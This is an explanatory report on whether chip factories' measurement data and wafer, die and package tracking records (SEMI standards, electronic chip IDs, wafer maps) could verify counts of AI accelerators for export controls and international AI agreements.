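# Using chip-factory measurement and tracking records to verify counts of AI accelerators

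## What would a count of AI chips from the factory onward involve?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, which is mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. The best-known are NVIDIA's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), but Google and Amazon have their own. A typical accelerator has one or more dies of computing logic beside stacks of fast memory in a single package. A die is one chip cut from a wafer, a silicon disc that carries many copies of it.

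Two groups want to know how many AI accelerators exist. The first is export control officials. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to send the more powerful accelerators to China, and that requirement is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when chips are diverted. The second is researchers who have drafted agreements for states to limit AI training, which would require each side to know roughly how much hardware the other has. Counting at the factory is an obvious approach for both groups because only a few factories, known as fabs, can make the chips, and they already measure and track every wafer for commercial reasons. It is much less clear whether an outsider could rely on a total taken from those records.

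### From a design to a server

NVIDIA designs its data-center GPUs but relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, from wafer fabrication to packaging, according to its *Annual Review* (2026). Some designers also share the design work. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that Google develops its TPU accelerators with Broadcom, and that Amazon's Annapurna Labs gets help on its Trainium chips from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI credits these chips to Google and Amazon, since they design them and run them in their own data centers. Anyone drawing up a register of chips by designer would also have to decide whom to credit when design work is shared.

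The design goes to a maker of photomasks, the stencils through which a machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and then to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. NVIDIA names two foundries, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. The foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on 300 mm wafers, which is a slow process. When Epoch AI works back from accelerator sales to the components used, it assumes a lag of 12 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. A good part of a quarter's output is therefore still in production at any moment, and the wafers that leave the fab this month will mostly go into accelerators sold in later months.

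The next step is wafer test, in which probes touch each die while it is still part of the wafer to find out which ones work. The share that work is the yield, and before this test the number of good dies on a wafer is a prediction. A saw then separates the dies. On its blog, the supply-chain vendor LeanSupplAI (2026) places wafer test at the foundry or at the first OSAT. An OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company) packages and tests chips from other firms' fabs.

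Other companies make the memory. NVIDIA buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several memory dies in a stack, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory into one working unit. NVIDIA uses TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Packaging used to be a cheap last step. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that it now determines power use, data speed and the usable yield of a product with several expensive dies inside. An accelerator first exists at this step, and some of the parts made before it will never end up in a working product.

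After packaging, chips go through final test and burn-in, a period of running under stress to expose early failures. Contract manufacturers then mount the packages on boards. NVIDIA names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its final products. Server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Supermicro build the resulting modules into servers and racks. They also add less costly components, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) numbers in the thousands. One of NVIDIA's liquid-cooled Blackwell systems connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

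Most of this chain is in Asia, though NVIDIA has begun a second one in the United States, with TSMC making chips in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL packaging them, and Foxconn and Wistron assembling supercomputers in Texas. In both chains, an accelerator passes through several companies before it reaches a customer, first as part of a wafer, then as a package, and then as part of a server. Because the unit being counted changes along the way, the companies' totals can differ even if they all report honestly.

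### Correct and complete

In arms control and similar fields, verification means that one party declares something about itself and another looks for evidence that the declaration is true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the term slightly more broadly, for any process or tool that raises one party's confidence that another is keeping to the rules, usually by catching violations. For chips, the declaration would be a count with some detail, such as the number of accelerators of a given type that a given plant made in a given quarter.

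A declared chip count can be wrong in two ways. It may be incorrect, because the plant did not make what it declared or some of the chips are no longer where the declaration puts them. It may also be incomplete, because there are other chips besides the declared ones. Nuclear inspectors check for both problems, which they call correctness and completeness. In a report to its governors, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2013) stated that its comprehensive safeguards agreements give it the right and the obligation to check the two together. Its aim is credible assurance that no declared material has gone to weapons and that no undeclared nuclear activity exists.

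The IAEA's safeguards used to concentrate on declared material at declared sites. Then undeclared material and activities came to light at undeclared locations in some states that had comprehensive safeguards agreements (IAEA 2022). A program to strengthen the system began in 1993 and led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, under which states report much more than before.

For those states, the glossary lists three things that inspectors try to detect: diversion of declared material, undeclared production at a declared facility, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. The IAEA has no role in chips, but the same problems could arise with accelerators. Some may go missing from the declared stock, a known fab may make more than it reports, or a fab or warehouse may be unreported. Factory records bear directly on the first problem. They help with the second only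 so far as they cover every wafer processed in the building, including those the owner describes as something other than AI chips. They are close to useless for the third, since an undeclared plant submits no records.

Inspectors also depend on cooperation most when they check completeness. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* concluded that the agency could not deal with the problem effectively "without a high level of co-operation with the State." Even with cooperation, absolute assurance is not possible, according to the glossary.

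A chip count would also need a starting point, as nuclear inspections did. Full nuclear safeguards do not apply to uranium ore and start only when the material is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. Blank wafers are a bit like ore, because most become phone processors, memory or other chips that are not AI accelerators, and a count that started with them would take in most of the electronics industry. Starting at the finished server would keep the count small but leave every earlier step unwatched.

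### Whose word is in doubt

Under export controls, the doubt is usually about what the customer says. The clearest official account is *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The rule concerns "front-end fabricators," BIS's term for companies that make chips to another party's design. A customer can tell a fabricator that a chip is less powerful than it really is, and the fabricator may have trouble finding out. Its contract may forbid it to analyze the design file. Even when it can analyze the file, performance is hard to judge, and if another firm does the packaging, the fabricator may never see the finished product.

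So BIS preferred facts that do not depend on the customer. The foundry knows which process node (the generation of manufacturing technology, such as 7 nm or 3 nm) it used, and it can establish the number of transistors together with the packaging firm. Officials use the foundry's records to test the customer's claims. The foundry could lose a sale if the claims fail, which is a separate problem, but nobody starts by assuming that it has falsified its logs.

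The situation changes under an agreement between rival states, because the government that may be cheating is the one whose laws the fab obeys and whose police can enter it at night. A wafer log from that fab is part of the government's own declaration, so an inspector would need something else to check it against. The inspector may also be refused entry. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists factory inspections among the methods that need the suspected country's consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty of this kind, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap the scale of AI training, and makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Scher and Thiergart likewise assume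 that the violators to worry about are states with ample resources.

The two cases can overlap. TSMC's main fabs are in Taiwan, so in a bargain between Washington and Beijing the records for most of NVIDIA's chips would belong to neither side, though few people in Beijing would consider them neutral. Some tools may work in both cases. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sorts the checks that regulators could introduce within about a year by whether they concern a chip's location, user or use, and suggests that the same checks could help monitor a future international agreement. But a check that works because the exporter wants to stay on good terms with BIS is much less effective when the exporter answers to the government under suspicion.

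### Why start at the factory

Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for the data centers where the chips end up. The supply chain is narrow, and hidden data centers are hard to find. Advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across many sites, also mean that a violator might not need a big data center. Scher and Thiergart think it could become necessary to monitor fairly small sites, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of an amount that could contribute to a large run from a distance.

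*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement measures for AI agreements, also argues that it is feasible to follow each new chip from fabrication to its installation in a controlled facility, because there are only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and suppliers of the most advanced lithography machines. The paper adds that a secret fab could not produce frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complicated to build unnoticed. If that is right, it removes much of the risk from undeclared plants, which factory records cannot reveal and which have been a problem for nuclear inspectors.

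The advantage disappears once an accelerator leaves the chain. One person can carry the module, and Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s, an NVIDIA model from 2022, at about $500,000, or a little over $30,000 each. Sixteen is also the largest group of H100s that their draft would allow outside monitored facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that acquiring chips outside an agreement, for instance in transit, gets easier the fewer chips a violator needs, although it finds no number at which its approach fails altogether. A 72-GPU rack is harder to lose track of than a module, but NVIDIA still sells smaller systems and single modules.

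A factory count also leaves out chips made before it begins. A count that began now would miss the nearly 9 gigawatts of Blackwell systems that NVIDIA says its large customers had deployed by the end of its 2026 fiscal year. Scher and colleagues therefore leave the existing stock to intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement, and use supply-chain tracking only for new production.

### Two meanings of traceability

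In fabs, "traceability" has two unrelated meanings, and both come up in any proposal to rely on factory records.

The first comes from the science of measurement. JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines *metrological traceability* as a property that a measurement result has when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. If a microscope measures a line on a wafer as 20 nanometers wide, metrological traceability connects that figure to an agreed standard of length.

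The second sense, which the international chemistry body IUPAC calls *object traceability*, is the ability to trace an object's history, application or location. For a product, this can include the origin of its parts, how it was processed and where it went after delivery. A count of chips needs this kind of traceability, also called product traceability. Both bodies recommend the longer terms wherever "traceability" alone might confuse people, as it surely might in a discussion between chip engineers and treaty lawyers.

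A fab could have metrological traceability without product traceability, or the reverse. Its instruments might be perfectly calibrated while nobody can say which customer received a given wafer, or it might have flawless shipping records for chips it never measured. Metrological traceability would matter to an outsider who wanted to compare readings from two factories, or to repeat a reading later on a different instrument and expect the same result. JCGM warns that it does not guarantee the absence of mistakes. It also does not establish a wafer's identity. A well-calibrated microscope gives a reliable line width for whatever wafer a technician puts under it, but the tracking system is needed to show whether that wafer is the one named on the label.

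## What do chip factories measure, and what can the measurements tell an outsider?

A wafer for an advanced chip can go through 600 to 800 process steps over about three months, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Tool Matching Getting Tougher Across Test & Metrology*. Small errors at these steps add up, so fabs measure wafers throughout the process. A fab that checked only at the end would have months of spoiled wafers in the line by the time it found a problem. NIST, the US government's standards institute, estimated in 2022 that measurement plays a role in up to half of manufacturing steps, and that up to 30% of a fab's tools measure wafers or find defects.

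Engineers call the measuring metrology and the search for defects inspection. Metrology has to put an accurate number on something, such as the width of a line. In inspection, as imec's *Linking metrology needs to the evolving logic technology roadmap* explains, the size of a flaw matters less than finding it anywhere on the wafer. (Imec is a Belgian research center that develops chipmaking processes with the industry.)

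### Line widths, films and alignment

After a lithography machine prints a pattern on a wafer, a scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam across selected lines and records the electrons that come back. The edges of each line stand out in the image, and software measures the distance between them. The factory gets an image and a width in nanometers for each place on a preset list. Engineers check the widths because a transistor with the wrong dimensions may switch too slowly or leak current. If the widths drift, engineers can correct the process for later wafers.

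Even measuring a width takes some interpretation, because real lines are wider at some heights than at others and the software needs a model of how the electron signal relates to the shape of the surface. In *Titanic overconfidence*, Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026) revisited an earlier comparison of three methods on lines about 13 nm wide. Transmission electron microscopy, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the sample, gave 12.9 nm. Scanning electron microscopy gave 13.4 nm and X-ray scattering 12.6 nm. Each result had a stated uncertainty of 0.2 or 0.3 nm, too small to explain the gap between the last two, so the stated uncertainties had missed some of the error. Allowing for it, the team put the width at 13.0 nm, plus or minus 0.8 nm. The industry's roadmap sets a target of plus or minus 0.17 nm by 2028.

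Optical tools are fast and leave the wafer unharmed. For a plain film, an ellipsometer reflects polarized light off the surface and calculates the thickness from the change in polarization. For fine patterns, fabs use scatterometry. The tool lights up a patch of identical lines and records how they scatter the light, and software searches for the line shape that would produce the same scattering. *Mixed Noise and Posterior Estimation with Conditional DeepGEM* (2024) treats this search as an inverse problem, in which Maxwell's equations predict the scattering from a known shape.

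Dixson and colleagues write the general case as S = P(m; q), where S is the signal, m is the quantity the engineer wants, such as a line's width, and q is everything else that affects the signal, such as the slope of the line's walls. The tool records S, and software calculates m from it. If two combinations of width and slope give almost the same signal, the calculated width depends on the slope assumed in the software. Even so, one quick reading gives the factory width, height and profile, and imec reports that fabs soon came to depend on the technique for monitoring advanced processes.

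A chip has many patterned layers, and each one has to line up with the layer below. The misalignment is called overlay error, which *Calibration-based overlay sensing with minimal-footprint targets* (2021) describes as a key quantity in wafer metrology. Fabs typically measure it by printing small gratings in the layers and reading the offset from the light they scatter. Semiconductor Engineering puts the tolerance at less than 0.3 nm for a 3 nm feature. Fabs use the readings to correct the placement of later layers. They usually measure only a few positions and estimate the rest with a model of how the wafer has deformed, which leaves appreciable uncertainty between the measured positions.

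### Defects and electrical tests

Defect inspection relies on the dies on a wafer all looking alike. In the traditional method, software subtracts a reference image from an image of the wafer and flags any difference above a threshold. Engineers use the resulting map of suspected defects to trace the machine or step responsible. According to *Multi-Period Texture Contrast Enhancement for Low-Contrast Wafer Defect Detection and Segmentation* (2026), simple thresholds work poorly when there is normal variation in the process, and general-purpose neural networks often miss faint defects against a busy, repeating background.

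Optical inspection can cover a large area, but defects in the newest processes may be 10 nm across or smaller. Electron beams can find defects that small but are too slow to map a full wafer, so imec recommends combining the two methods. A clean inspection report means only that the tool found no defects of the kinds it can detect in the places it inspected.

None of this proves that a circuit works. Fabs therefore build simple devices, such as single transistors and resistors, in the narrow strips between dies where the saw will later cut, and measure their electrical properties with probes. Palumbo (2021) explains that the results show whether the process is in control and help identify wrongly processed wafers. The results do not correlate directly with the full die, whose circuits are separate. The saw destroys most of these devices, so nobody can repeat the tests on a finished chip.

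Wafer test, at the end of the line, passes or fails every die. Electronics360's *Three big semiconductor test probe challenges* (2026) describes it as a screen that separates failing devices before packaging. The test gives a result for each position on the wafer, and the yield is the number of passing dies divided by the total. This is probably the most useful fab measurement for counting chips.

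The company chooses its own pass mark, though. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology’s Growing Role In Reducing False Defects* describes how electrical noise, the mechanics of the test socket and the depth of probe marks can together push a good device's measurements past a limit. Two honest companies could test identical wafers and record different yields.

### Keeping a process within limits

The fab compares most of these readings with limits, often on a control chart. An engineer plots the average of a few readings from each batch, in time order, around a center line. By convention, the limits lie three standard deviations of the average above and below that line, at μ ± 3σ/√n, where μ is the normal average, σ is the standard deviation of single readings and n is the number of readings in each average. Suppose a film should be 10 nm thick, single readings have a standard deviation of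 0.2 nm, and the fab averages four of them. The limits are then 9.7 and 10.3 nm. If the readings follow a bell curve, chance alone puts about one point in 370 outside the limits. A higher rate suggests that something has changed, such as a worn part or a bad batch of chemicals.

Control limits come from the past behavior of the process, while a product's specification comes from what the chip needs to work, so a wafer can fall outside a control limit and still be good enough to sell. An outsider would get the count wrong by treating every alarm as a lost wafer, or by assuming that a chart without alarms meant that every die worked.

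Fabs also leave many wafers unmeasured. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, and a fab may measure a few from a lot at one step and none at the next. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) repeatedly advises measuring only what is needed, because too many measurements waste time and money and too few lead to a loss of control. A missing thickness reading therefore does not indicate a missing wafer, since most wafers may have no reading for that step.

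Virtual metrology predicts results for wafers that were not physically measured. A model trained on measured wafers makes the predictions from conditions recorded by sensors on the process tool, such as temperature, power and gas flow. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) presents such models as a complement to physical metrology and a partial replacement for it. The models are hard to keep accurate. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) notes that measured examples are scarce, processes drift, and a model has to work across different tools and conditions.

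Virtual metrology relies on tool sensors, which record data even for wafers that no microscope examined, so tool logs can cover more of the production than measurements do. But an estimated film thickness comes from the factory's own model, so an inspector would have to know which numbers in a file came from an instrument and which from a model. Imec's metrologists raise a related concern about automation in their own field: "how will we guarantee the physical meaning of measured data?"

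### Calibration and its gaps

Metrological traceability needs physical references, and NIST makes some of them. Quality Digest describes a set of crystalline silicon lines, 40 to 275 nm wide, whose regularly spaced atoms serve as the marks on a ruler. A fab or toolmaker measures a line, compares the result with the certified width and corrects the instrument.

Film measurements also need reference samples. NIST had twelve 200 mm wafers coated with 8 nm of hafnia, an insulator common in transistors, for a batch of test wafers that it planned to sell from summer 2026. It measured one wafer with X-rays at nine points and by ellipsometry at more than 100, and it cut up four for closer study. The results from the pieces help characterize the wafers left whole.

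Factories calibrate their tools mostly to make them agree with one another. Engineers start with a standard wafer traceable to NIST and adjust each tool until the important outputs match. At advanced nodes they may repeat this every day, shift or lot. The resulting measurements are precise, meaning that repeated readings agree closely, but not necessarily accurate, meaning close to the true value. Chris Mack, co-founder of the measurement company Fractilia, told Semiconductor Engineering that the industry would love accuracy, but "we almost always settle for precision." If the target number reliably gives a good yield, it matters little to the fab whether a line labeled 13 nm is really 13.4 nm.

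Dixson and colleagues show how all the tools in a factory can give the same wrong measurement. Two electron microscopes with slightly different beam angles will measure different widths for the same line, so engineers add an offset to one of them. If they added the same extra amount to every tool's offset, the measurements would still match. Matching measurements are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. If an inspector's separate instrument gave a slightly different figure from the fab's, that would be normal and would not by itself suggest cheating.

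In 2022, NIST held workshops to ask the chip industry where its measurements fell short, and more than 800 people attended. NIST sorted the answers into seven "grand challenges." Some are about physics, since existing tools cannot look deep enough into stacked structures and no single tool can make all the measurements a modern chip needs. Two concern provenance, or roughly product traceability. NIST's *Metrology Gaps in the Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2023) then set ten research priorities, including trust in the supply chain, better measurement services, and standards that would let equipment and software from different companies work together.

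As recently as 2023, the US standards institute, NIST, was treating proof of a chip's origin as a research subject. NIST wanted to protect buyers from counterfeits and from chips with malicious circuits added before they reach the buyer, whereas an export control official worries that a genuine chip has gone to the wrong buyer. A way to authenticate chips might help with both problems, but it would not show where the rest of a production run went.

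### What the data can and cannot establish

Measurement data are most useful for identifying the process node. Node names such as "7 nm" no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip, but each generation has its own combination of spacings, materials and transistor shapes. The spacing of the finest features differs by several nanometers between, for example, a 7 nm and a 5 nm process, so the 0.8 nm uncertainty that concerns metrologists is not a major obstacle. Variants of the same generation are harder to tell apart.

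Die size is also easy to determine. The pattern on a wafer repeats, and the distance between repeats gives the dimensions of the die and the number that fit on the wafer. The sequence of process steps and alignment readings shows the number of patterned layers. Some processes split a single layer between two or more masks, which imec describes as a way to print smaller features, so there can be more exposures than layers.

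Measurements are a poorer guide to how many wafers a fab has processed, because the estimate depends entirely on the sampling rate. If a fab measured three wafers from every lot of 25 at some step, 300 measured wafers would correspond to 2,500 processed ones. But a fab has good reason to sample more when a process is new or unstable and less once it settles down. Tool logs and wafer-test results are better sources, and the fab's tracking system, which records the location of every wafer, is better still. Wafer test also gives the yield, though this depends on the pass/fail limits the company chooses. Converting wafers and yields into an accelerator count takes further arithmetic and several assumptions.

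Line widths and film thicknesses do not identify a chip's customer or end use. A phone processor and an AI accelerator made on the same process could have the same readings at many steps. The layout is more informative. A very large die filled with repeated computing blocks suggests an accelerator, but a gaming graphics chip could look much the same, and the layout does not show whose data center the chip will end up in.

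Measurements made before packaging cannot determine an accelerator's performance, because the accelerator does not exist yet and its speed depends partly on how much memory is placed beside the logic and how fast the designer chooses to run it. Eli Roth, a manager at the tester company Teradyne, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone patterning a device looks at widths and film thicknesses but has "no idea what that device is eventually going to do." Roth was talking about quality and reliability in use, but the remark applies at least as well to a regulator's question about computing power.

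### Records made for engineers

A fab collects all this to find out why some dies fail, and it chooses which wafers to measure, what limits to set, and what to leave unrecorded with that purpose in mind. Its engineers want a sample that catches drift early and costs little, so they can ignore wafers that nobody suspects of a fault, whereas an inspector would want a sample that no part of the production could escape. The inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe for an AI agreement would check other things, such as whether a fab has the capacity it claims and whether it is making chips without permission. They would use visits, cameras, interviews and inventory audits, none of which are part of a yield database.

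NIST says a fab produces up to 15 terabytes of data per day, much of it scattered or poorly used. Dieter Rathei, who runs the yield-analysis company DR Yield, told Semiconductor Engineering that perhaps 90% of the work is getting good, properly labeled data into the system. In the same article, Brad Perkins of Nordson, which makes inspection equipment, estimated that companies follow published standards only about 80% of the way. A government analyst would face a large volume of files that the fab's own engineers find hard to combine, with labels and exceptions that mostly only those engineers understand.

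Fabs take these measurements for commercial reasons and lose money if the numbers are wrong, so they have a strong reason to keep their working data accurate. That should reassure an export control official more than it would an inspector from a rival state, because the inspector can't tell from a thickness reading whether the file on the screen is the one the engineers used.

### Taking a finished chip apart

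Some evidence can be gathered without the factory. Commercial laboratories buy finished products, remove the package, photograph and measure the die, and then strip it layer by layer or cut through it to look at the transistors from the side. They compare the spacings, materials and shapes with those of chips whose origin they already know. Transmission electron microscopy is too slow and expensive for routine checks on a production line, but Dixson and colleagues note that it provides valuable data, and a laboratory with a few weeks to study one chip can use it.

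A chip's structure gives good clues to its generation. According to imec, the industry switched to a new gate insulator and a metal gate at the 45 nm node, moved to fin-shaped transistors at 22 nm, and has only recently brought transistors made of stacked sheets to market. Foundries also differ in how they build the same kind of transistor, so a laboratory can identify the manufacturer as well as the generation. NIST mentions such imaging and forensic methods as a way to detect counterfeits and malicious circuits.

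The method has already mattered for export controls. In 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and concluded that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made the processor on a 7 nm process. In 2024 it found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, although US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. TechInsights needed no permission or factory records for either finding, and the second contradicted what the paperwork should have shown.

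A teardown destroys the chip and gives information only about that chip. It can prove that a TSMC die reached Huawei, but it can't show how many others did or which customer ordered them. That information was in TSMC's order books and shipping records.

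## How are wafers and individual chips followed through production?

A foundry can look up who ordered a die because it has tracked the wafer since before the first layer was added. Whenever the product changes form, from wafer to die to package, someone has to record what it was and what it became. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps In The IC Supply Chain*, Mike McIntyre of Onto Innovation, which sells inspection equipment and factory software, argues that clear records of these changes should be enough to trace any unit within one factory. Problems tend to start when the unit leaves it.

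Much of the record-keeping follows published standards from SEMI, a trade association of chipmakers and their suppliers. The standards are voluntary, but they let machines from different makers work together in one fab, so an outsider could expect broadly similar records in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona.

### From a blank wafer to a tested die

Chipmakers mark wafers so that they can trace the manufacturing process afterwards, according to Nguyen in *Major Revision to Specification for Alphanumeric Marking of Silicon Wafers*. A laser burns dots into the back of the wafer to form a small two-dimensional code. The standard for 300 mm wafers is SEMI T7, in which SEMI (1997) set the code's shape, size and content, including extra data that lets a scanner detect and correct errors. Wafers of 100 to 200 mm have 12 characters on the front under an older standard, SEMI M12.

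Each lot of wafers travels in a closed carrier called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod). SEMI lists its mechanical specification for these carriers, E47.1, as inactive but still valid. When a vehicle delivers a carrier to a machine, the machine and the factory's central computer confirm the carrier's identifier and then check that the wafers are in the expected slots, as SEMI E87 specifies. The standard also covers carriers delivered by hand.

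A fab that follows E87 therefore counts the wafers in a carrier each time it docks, and repeats this hundreds of times during production. This is probably the closest thing in a chip factory to a nuclear inspector's count of fuel rods. The fab is only counting occupied slots, though, so a machine has to read a wafer's mark to identify it.

The central computer runs the manufacturing execution system, or MES. It holds the full route for each lot, picks an available machine, checks that the machine is allowed to do the job, and selects the recipe, meaning the settings for that step. It then stores which machine did the work, when it started and finished, and any measurements that followed. These records build up into a long file for each lot because production takes many steps. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* puts a fab's process at more than 1,400 steps, about twice Semiconductor Engineering's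 figure for an advanced wafer, though Siemens sells an MES and the two sources may define a step differently.

The machines come from many companies and have to report to the MES in a common language. SEMI E5 (SECS-II), first published in 1982, defines the form and meaning of the messages. It sorts them into "streams" by type of activity, with "functions" inside each stream. SEMI says that E30 (GEM) defines which of those messages a machine should use, in what situations, and what should happen as a result. SEMI E90 covers the tracking of wafers inside a machine. SEMI explains that under E90 the factory system manages the information about wafers and the machine has to supply it. The full history of a wafer is therefore in a database that the fab's owner runs, and each machine has data only on its own step.

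The records cover only lots and wafers until wafer test, when the tester gives each die position a code for pass or a type of failure. These codes form a table of rows and columns called a wafer map. Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* describes a header with the date and the equipment that made the map, followed by the map itself, which the packaging machines use to find the good dies.

The standard for these maps is SEMI E142. According to SEMI (2005), it covers the data needed to report, store and transmit maps of wafers, frames, strips and trays, so the same format can be used to track a die from the wafer to the tray that holds the finished part. One MES vendor's manual, Critical Manufacturing's *Substrate Map*, lists separate maps for test codes, device identifiers and transfers. A wafer map is better than a yield figure for counting because the total can be checked against positions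 on a real wafer.

### A number inside the chip

During wafer test, the tester can also write a number called an electronic chip ID (ECID) into each die, using memory cells that can be written only once. A typical ECID contains the lot, the wafer, the position on the wafer and the test program version, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*. Some of the bits are written at wafer test and others after packaging.

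Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes the 64-bit ID number in one of the company's microcontrollers, a far simpler chip than an accelerator. The number has 24 bits for the lot, six for the wafer and 16 for the chip's position on the wafer. Six bits allow for 64 wafers, more than enough for a 25-wafer lot, and 24 bits allow for almost 17 million lots. Microchip's *Signature Row* describes a serial number made of the same three elements. The chip's processor can read this number but cannot write or erase it.

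Anyone who knows the format of such a number can use it to tell which wafer a chip came from without asking the foundry, but only the foundry can say who ordered that wafer's lot.

Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC must have put an identifier in each AI chip it has made and kept a database of them. Cankaya infers this from industry practice, not from any statement by TSMC, and it is not publicly confirmed for every accelerator. The inference is reasonable because without such a database TSMC would find it hard to connect a failed package to its wafer.

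ECIDs may also be falling out of use. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability* reports that the memory cells storing them become less reliable as transistors shrink, and that designers have been moving to physically unclonable functions (PUFs). A common type uses the pattern of ones and zeros that a block of memory shows when it first gets power, which differs from chip to chip because of tiny random differences between transistors. Companies adopted PUFs mainly for security. The random pattern contains no lot or wafer number, so it can be used to trace a chip to its wafer only if someone reads it at wafer test and records it with the die's position.

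### From loose dies to a marked package

After a saw cuts the wafer, a machine picks off the good dies and places them on a package substrate, the small board that will connect them to the rest of the computer. (SEMI's titles also use "substrate" for wafers.) Gerard John of Amkor, one of the largest OSATs, described the next steps to Semiconductor Engineering. Each package substrate arrives with a grid of dots, 14 by 14 or 16 by 16, that encodes its lot number and its position on the panel it came from. At each stage of assembly, a camera scans the grid and the system records the process and equipment used. In the final packaging step, a laser marks a new code on the outside of the package, and the system links that code to the substrate's.

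A die can be traced without any mark of its own, as long as every machine reports which position it took the die from and where it put it. Dave Huntley of PDF Solutions, a company that sells data analysis to chipmakers, calls this a virtual identifier. He recommends adding physical identifiers because they "anchor a device into the real world." A physical number on the die gives someone a way to check the history that the machines reported.

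SEMI's T19 standard covers marks on individual devices, from bare dies to packaged parts. Its more ambitious T23 standard is designed to give each device, whether it contains one chip or several, a traceable identifier from chip manufacture to its place in a finished system (SEMI, 2019). Semiconductor Engineering's *The Need For Traceability In Auto Chips* summarizes the minimum requirements as a unique identifier on each device that people outside the factory can read and that the supplier can connect to its manufacturing and test data. The supplier does not have to hand over those data.

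T23 also keeps the identifier uninformative. Before the standard came out, Dave Huntley wrote for SEMI that the identifier should not reveal what the device is, its lot number or how many devices were in the shipment, because hackers and competitors could use such details. A customs officer who scanned a pallet of packages could therefore be unable to tell from the identifiers alone whether they belonged to accelerators or other chips.

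### Why companies paid for all this

Fabs started tracking wafers to help their own engineers find the causes of defects. When some chips test badly, engineers look for something the bad ones have in common, such as having gone through the same etching machine on the same afternoon. The same approach works in packaging. If substrates from one corner of a panel fail more often at final test, their position is a clue to the cause.

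Customers then wanted the same ability. Ron DiGiuseppe of Synopsys, a maker of chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that carmakers expect no more than 10 defects per billion parts over a car's 16-year life. Suppliers also have to pass quality audits and be able to find the source of a failure. According to the same article, a defective part costs roughly ten times more with each later step at which it is found. SEMI's *Smart and Efficient Supply Chain Integration* also connects T23 to demands for "zero defects." Huntley, in *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID*, adds uses such as pairing devices and protecting against liability.

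According to Huntley's account for SEMI, chip buyers pressed for T23 because they wanted a single standard they could cite in purchase orders. A buyer would read the identifier on each delivered device and reject any whose identifier was unreadable or did not match the shipping information. Its suppliers would do the same with their own suppliers. If everyone did this, every delivery between companies would produce a count of the devices in it.

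The main reason to track a data-center GPU is financial, since car safety rules do not apply to it. An accelerator package contains several expensive parts, and one bad die can ruin the rest. Assemblers can also use test data to match dies of similar speed and power before joining them.

Recalls are the most relevant of these purposes to counting. A carmaker that finds a faulty chip wants to know where the others from the same batch went, and so does an export investigator who finds a TSMC die in the wrong product. But the investigator can tolerate less error. A recall has mostly worked if the carmaker finds 97% of the suspect parts, while the investigator is looking for the other 3%.

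### Where chips drop out of the records

Lots are an unreliable unit for counting. Wafers leave their lot for extra processing or rework, Dieter Rathei of DR Yield told Semiconductor Engineering. Engineers also split lots to test different settings and merge them again later, and wafers occasionally break. Someone counting lot numbers could count a split lot twice. Wafer identifiers solve the problem if the fab logs each move, but factories grind wafers thinner before cutting them, which can remove the code on the back. Keyence's *Laser Marking Wafers In The Semiconductor Industry* lists a second marking after grinding among the usual uses of lasers in the production line.

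Cutting the wafer causes a larger problem, because one tracked object becomes many. Siemens warns that a system built around lots loses the necessary detail once the dies are separated. If a lot has 1,000 devices, tracking them one by one takes 1,000 transactions at every step. Siemens says older software can take seconds for each, so factories either slow down or build workarounds. Siemens makes these claims while advertising a faster product. The problem should also be milder for accelerators than for microcontrollers, because accelerator dies are large and a wafer holds few of them.

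Each die's identity depends on its row and column, but *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* (Sun, 2026) explains that the coordinates in wafer-test data depend on the test machine and its recipe, and probably do not match those in E142. The packaging machines use only the E142 coordinates. SEMI's task force proposed an addition to the standard that would translate between the two systems, and planned to put it to a vote in August and September 2026. A mismatch would lead an engineer to investigate the wrong die, but it matters much less for a count, since a map that is off by one row still has the same number of dies.

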